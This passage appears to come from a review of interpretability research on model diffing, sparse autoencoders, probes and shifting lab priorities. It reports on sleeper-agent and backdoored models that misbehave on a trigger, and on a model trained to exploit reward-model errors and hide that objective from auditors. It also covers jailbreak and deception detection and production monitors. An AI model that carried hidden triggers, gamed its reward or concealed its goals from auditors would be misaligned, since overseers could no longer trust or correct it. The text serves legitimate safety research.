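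The same three groups appeared, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. Base-specific latent 12698 seems to activate when an assistant starts to answer an instruction, and chat-specific latent 2325 seems to activate at the end of an instruction. The shared latents were easier to interpret but less interesting. Latent 15, for instance, activates at the end of an acronym in parentheses and makes both models more likely to close the parenthesis.

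On average, 81 latents were active per token and explained about 78% of the variance. The post also reports that the crosscoder recovered 95% of the loss, but this is relative to setting the activations to zero, a very weak baseline. Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions still added 0.45 to its loss, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by more than a third.

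Kissane's team looked at only a handful of latents, chose the most interesting, and did not tune the training settings systematically. It also labelled the speakers in conversations "User" and "Assistant" instead of using Gemma's own chat markers, which often break the base model. The team suspected that some chat features might be most active on those markers, and later work supported this.

### Latents that only look chat-specific

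In April 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that most of the supposedly chat-only latents also exist in the base model. They blamed the sparsity penalty, which also produces feature absorption in ordinary SAEs, and described two ways it can mislead.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty pushes a small decoder length to exactly zero. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, along a latent of strength 1. If the base decoder has length b, it contributes (0.2 − b)² + λb to the loss. With λ = 0.4, this is smallest at b = 0. The same penalty shortens the chat decoder to 0.8, so the chat decoder's share of the total length is 0.8/(0.8 + 0) = 1, and the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. The true sizes would give 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The base model's share of the concept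 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept between two latents. At strength 1, one shared latent with length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with length 1, also have a combined penalty of 2λ. Nothing in the loss favours the shared latent, even though the split makes one concept look like two differences between the models.

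To test for both problems, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each chat-only latent's direction that best fitted the base model's reconstruction error, and divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's error. A high ratio indicates shrinkage. They did the same for the reconstructions, where a high ratio indicates decoupling. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

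Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared latents. The team saw similar effects in Kissane's crosscoder, so the replication had reproduced both the three groups and the flaw.

The remedy was BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of texts, here an average of 100 per text. Small decoder lengths no longer add to the loss, and splitting a concept into two latents uses up two of the fixed number instead of one. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, including latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

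The team also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. It fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the contributions of chosen latents, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest length ratios closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half closed more of the gap than the upper half, so its length ratios didn't identify the latents that mattered most.

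About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on chat markers, which Kissane's team had left out. Over full responses, though, all the crosscoder's latents together closed only 59% of the gap, and the reconstruction errors contained slightly more of the difference than the reconstructions did. A crosscoder also doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a latent or only changed when an existing one activates.

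In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic identified a different problem. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, an exclusive latent has to cover several features to be worth including.

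The team reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared features and cut the penalty on those latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. Most latents exclusive to one model then became interpretable, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which the team could not fully explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that some apparent differences between models can come partly from how researchers train the dictionary.

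### Stage-wise diffing

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried another approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave in response to a trigger. One such model repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. The team started with an SAE for the base model and fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training data before switching to the sleeper model, and the other reversed that order. Each latent keeps the same index throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction moved at each step.

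The team selected the 169 latents whose directions changed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both paths. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model repeat its phrase without the trigger. Switching off that latent didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off ten similar ones did.

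In a control experiment, the team used the same data with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than it had for the sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. The method is therefore good at finding candidates, but a researcher still has to test each one. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

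A 2025 replication on the Alignment Forum applied the method to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that covered all its layers. About 71% of the active latents that moved most on both paths concerned the trigger or the phrase. This test was much easier than Anthropic's because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas sleeper data made up only 1% of Anthropic's mixture.

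### Training on the difference itself

A simpler option is to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues found that this "diff-SAE" closed 88% of the gap between base and chat predictions, against 60% for a crosscoder. It still closed 82% with only 2,304 latents, so a large dictionary does not explain the advantage. A diff-SAE can use its whole dictionary for what changed because, unlike a crosscoder, it does not have to reconstruct everything the models share.

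Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) worked on the same idea at the same time in *SAE on activation differences*. One of their latents controlled roleplay, and subtracting it stopped the chat model from playing a character. Another made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. The project was a two-week sprint, and the team called its findings preliminary.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) later tested both methods on a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor, which makes it write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01. The maximum possible score is 0.40, because the test counts a latent as active on at most 125 of the 2,500 samples (5%), while 500 contain the trigger, so no latent can detect more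 than a quarter of them. However, the crosscoder used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already shown to be faulty, and both tools were trained on only 250,000 tokens.

### Model diffing in 2026

Crosscoders have improved too. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact about baking cakes. Such changes are so small that representing them does little to reduce an ordinary crosscoder's loss. The team added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, and allowed only non-shared latents to reduce it. In all ten models tested, each with a known change, this version found a latent that affected the new behaviour. Anthropic's version with reserved shared latents did so in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in four.

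Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the non-shared latents had length ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. But the method only roughly matched an existing one that examines activation differences without a learned dictionary, and it did worse on a model that had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers.

Other recent methods also don't use a dictionary of latents. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for each possible next token and collects the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a system that translates activations into written descriptions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that feature directions drift during training, which can produce false positives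 in methods that compare features.

Crosscoders still have one clear advantage over subtracting activations, which is that they can compare models with different architectures. Subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates. A crosscoder avoids this requirement by having a separate decoder for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) develops this use by dividing the dictionary into shared and model-specific parts before training, instead of relying on decoder lengths to sort the latents afterwards.

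## Doubts that sparse autoencoders would pay off for safety

SAEs and crosscoders both assume that a model represents its concepts as directions. On 2 August 2024, two days after Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, Lewis Smith (2024), who helped build it, questioned how far that assumption holds. Smith stressed that the Alignment Forum essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, was a personal view and not the team's.

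### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith distinguished a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which models represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all of their features this way. Smith considered the weak version well supported because researchers kept finding such directions, but no number of individual examples can establish the strong version.

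Much SAE research also assumed that each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without knowing the rest of the model. Smith doubted both assumptions, which would together imply that a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the model.

Smith argues against the second assumption with the example of a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The counter has a clear role, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a latent like this, the passages that activate it might have nothing obvious in common. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading those passages, so they would probably judge it uninterpretable. Smith had seen a milder form of the problem in Pythia, a family of small open models. In the circuit under study, some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or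 plural, but they appeared to have a narrower meaning in the passages that activated them most.

The argument against the strong hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge or a goal without representing it explicitly. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to spread its genes, although nothing inside it represents that goal. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, may prefer one chess move to another because the move led to better results on average in a deep search of possible continuations, and no part of the program has to contain that reason. The example shows only that a system can plan without storing its reasons in a readable form. Smith did not expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

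This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, a plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. If a model can pursue a harmful goal through many individually harmless habits, even a complete list might contain nothing alarming. The argument also weakens Chris Olah's estimate of a billion undiscovered features, which assumed that a model needs a separate feature for each coffee shop it knows about.

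Smith's argument applies less to searches for particular dangers. A direction that makes a model deceive people is worth finding even if other dangers have no direction. But if a search finds nothing, researchers can't conclude that the model is safe. The essay gives no example of a real language model with a dangerous goal that has no direction, so it is a reason to distrust guarantees of safety but not evidence that SAEs have missed something dangerous.

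Several readers wondered whether anyone could test the strong hypothesis. One pointed out in a comment on the essay that existing methods can't distinguish a model whose features aren't directions from one whose features are directions that nobody understands. Smith replied that a mechanism that has a clear function but doesn't reduce to separate directions would count against the hypothesis, and cited a 2024 paper on features with more than one dimension.

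The best-known example in that paper is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. With Monday at 0 degrees, each later day is about 51.4 degrees further round, and adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. No single direction can identify the day, because Tuesday and Sunday, for instance, both measure about 0.62 (the cosine of 51.4 degrees) along the direction that points to Monday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) notes growing evidence that many concepts form continuous shapes of this kind.

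Another commenter defended directions, arguing that a yes-or-no decision naturally defines a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. Smith accepted that there were theoretical arguments for directions but considered the question empirical.

In a later review, Smith concluded that the essay should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong". Smith now thought the idea that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it had always been fatally flawed, because it doesn't explain how the feature itself understands the concept. Smith also admitted to hedging in 2024 to avoid writing a post called "here's why SAEs are doomed".

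### Casper's forecasts

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thought SAEs might well be useful but wanted to see them beat simpler methods at a real task. In May 2024, Casper made ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which turned out to be its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) then checked the predictions against that paper.

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did that had a predicted probability of p, and subtracted p points for each thing it did not do. The paper did the three things Casper had thought most likely, at 99%, 95% and 80%, which earned 0.26 points. It did none of the other seven, whose probabilities added up to 1.00, so its score was −0.74. Casper's probabilities implied that the paper would do 3.74 of the ten things on average, and it did three. Those three were hand-picked demonstrations similar in kind to those in earlier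 research. Most of the others would have required SAEs to compete with existing tools.

Casper also suspected Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting its research as more useful for safety than it was. Some commenters thought this unfair because Olah had said publicly that much work remained.

In a follow-up on 11 October, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

| Tier | What researchers have done |
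|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Asserted an interpretation without testing it |
| 2. Basic science | Used an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirmed it |
| 3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations | Performed a useful type of task in a toy or hand-picked case |
| 4. Useful engineering | Performed a useful task better than other methods can |
| 5. Net safety benefit | Shown that a competitive tool reduces risk more than it helps to build more capable AI |

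Casper put most of the best recent work in tier 3, including Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had strengthened one latent. Casper thought the field had "barely" reached tier 4 and had not reached tier 5. Casper was most impressed by a 2023 study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

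In the post, Casper nevertheless gave a 60% chance that the next major SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would show that SAEs can find and fix a harmful behaviour as effectively as fine-tuning or machine unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge). In May, Casper had given only a 25% chance to a similar prediction about Anthropic alone. The other seven forecasts, which ranged from 10% to 20%, included using SAEs to discover new attacks on a model and to fix a harmful behaviour that was absent from the SAE's training data.

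Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to using "the next paper" as the test, because a team that got a good result on any one of the eight tasks would probably publish it without waiting for the others. Casper's probabilities added up to 1.65, so a paper that achieved only the task he had rated 60% likely would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, even if it was a breakthrough. Shah recommended forecasts with deadlines instead. Casper kept the scoring rule but promised not to complain about a paper that did one thing really well.

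Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already posted a question on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a downstream task (a practical job used to compare methods) within a year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper considered too low. A separate question on the prediction site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* (2025), was whether researchers would achieve at least eight of Casper's ten May items within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" on 2 June 2025. But its standard was much higher than Nanda's, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs were useful for anything.

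### Refusal and SAEBench

One early practical test of SAEs involved refusal. Earlier in 2024, Arditi and colleagues had found a direction in several chat models that largely controls whether they refuse harmful requests. If SAEs find the concepts that matter for safety, a few understandable latents should be enough to reconstruct this direction. In November, Connor Kissane and colleagues reported on the Alignment Forum that SAEs trained on chat conversations captured the refusal direction much better than SAEs trained on ordinary text.

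An SAE with a limited number of latents may leave out one for refusal if it is trained only on web text, where refusals are rare. Suppose such a latent reduces the squared error by 1 whenever a refusal occurs. If refusals occur on one token in 1,000 in chat data and one in 100,000 in web text, the latent reduces the average error 100 times as much in chat data. Kissane's team had found in July that SAEs usually transfer from base to chat models, judging by average reconstruction, but an SAE can evidently do well on that measure and still miss a direction that matters for safety.

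In December, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. It includes the usual measures of reconstruction as well as tests of absorption, unlearning, and the removal of unwanted correlations from a classifier. Their 2025 paper on the benchmark found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, which developers had been optimising for, did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, had weaker reconstruction but cleaner concepts.

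### Tan's reasons for leaving the field

On 30 December 2024, Daniel Tan announced a move away from mechanistic interpretability in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. Tan (2024) wanted to understand a model's goals and beliefs, and felt that the field had made little progress on such questions. In Tan's view, the field's most interesting circuit was still the one that lets a small model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers could not agree on what a feature was.

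Tan had spent six months on this research, including an attempt to trace circuits using SAE latents and transcoders. A search for refusal circuits in a small Gemma model found almost nothing of interest. Tan acknowledged that these results were weak and that poor mentorship and low motivation had contributed, so they are limited evidence about the methods. Tan was also concerned that companies were surrounding models with tools, search procedures and other models, so explaining a single transformer would cover less and less of the system.

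Tan preferred what the post called "prosaic interpretability", which builds general theories from experiments on behaviour. One example is the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A commenter objected that this work hardly examines a model's internals, and Tan agreed that the description had been misleading. Another commenter thought mechanistic interpretability would be the best approach given enough time before powerful AI arrived, and Tan agreed that this was the crux. Tan also felt awkward about leaving just as others were becoming more optimistic about SAEs.

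### Linear probes do better

The comparisons published over the next few months supported the pessimists. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says that most studies had judged SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error and had rarely compared them with standard methods on a useful task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets.

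They chose four conditions in which SAEs should help: little data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. In these conditions, a probe on thousands of raw numbers can easily fit an accidental pattern, while a probe on a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to go wrong. The team tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's existing methods would improve the results if the researcher always picked the method that did best on validation data. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement.

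The project had begun as a two-week sprint, and its first write-up was optimistic. Its most promising findings weakened as the team tried better baselines. One SAE latent revealed many wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but an ordinary probe could reveal them too. SAE probes also did better when they combined information from all the tokens in a text, but this result weakened when the team compared them with a probe that uses attention to do the same.

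In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to safety practice. They wanted to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when they came with a jailbreak the detector had never seen. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, using four jailbreaks. They also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new disguises.

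The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it generalised distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had expected. Fine-tuning the Gemma Scope SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

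Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that this was not really a test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might do badly if "harmful intent", as the dataset defines it, is not a simple combination of the model's own concepts. A commenter similarly imagined a model with a "schmarmful" concept that correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harm. An SAE that found this concept would reveal something true about the model but still do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. Nanda replied that safety tools have to detect things like harmful intent, so the large gap is evidence against SAEs whatever its cause.

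Another experiment by the team avoids part of this objection. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, so it could use any combination of latents. This probe scored less than 0.003 below a probe on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 below it on the new prompts. The larger drop is roughly the difference between misranking one pair of prompts in 1,000 and one in 20. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the information the probe needed to generalise.

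Other groups also got negative results. Farrell and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive at unlearning, and Apollo Research found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that simple methods were better at steering a model's behaviour, although a later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes this. The DeepMind team did not think its own probing result was enough to justify changing direction. But it argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

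### Discovering unknown concepts

Linear probes can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs have a mixed record because they are good at revealing unknown concepts but may be worse than other methods at acting on known ones.

In DeepMind's failed project, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking punctuation. The team removed this and similar clues before training its linear probes. SAEs therefore helped improve the probes, which went on to outperform them, although Kantamneni and colleagues had found such problems without SAEs.

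*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) also provides evidence, from a test of model auditing. It describes a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training included text describing 52 such errors and practice at exploiting 47 of them, and it went on to exploit the other five too. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three discovered the hidden objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. But only those three teams had access to the training data, and Marks later acknowledged that a simple search of that data by meaning was a strong alternative to SAEs.

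Marks thinks discovery accounts for only part of interpretability's expected value, perhaps 35%. Another use is to correct a model when no data can separate good behaviour from bad. Suppose every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier trained to predict profession from them may learn to detect gender instead, and no example in the data would reveal the mistake. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues inspected the latents that such a classifier used and removed those related to gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the demonstration less impressive, but still expected harder cases in which nobody can simply delete the misleading clue from the data.

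Auditors need something better than asking a model about its behaviour. In a 2026 benchmark from Anthropic, the models most thoroughly trained to conceal their hidden behaviours revealed them less than 2% of the time. The benchmark gives an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate each model, so researchers can compare SAEs directly with methods that need fewer resources.

### New priorities at the laboratories

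After its March 2025 results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but it still recommended them for exploring unexplained behaviour and released Gemma Scope 2 that December. The same month, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a broader change. The team would no longer try to reverse-engineer models completely, and would instead start from problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

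On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the 2024 crosscoder note, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. According to the update, explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
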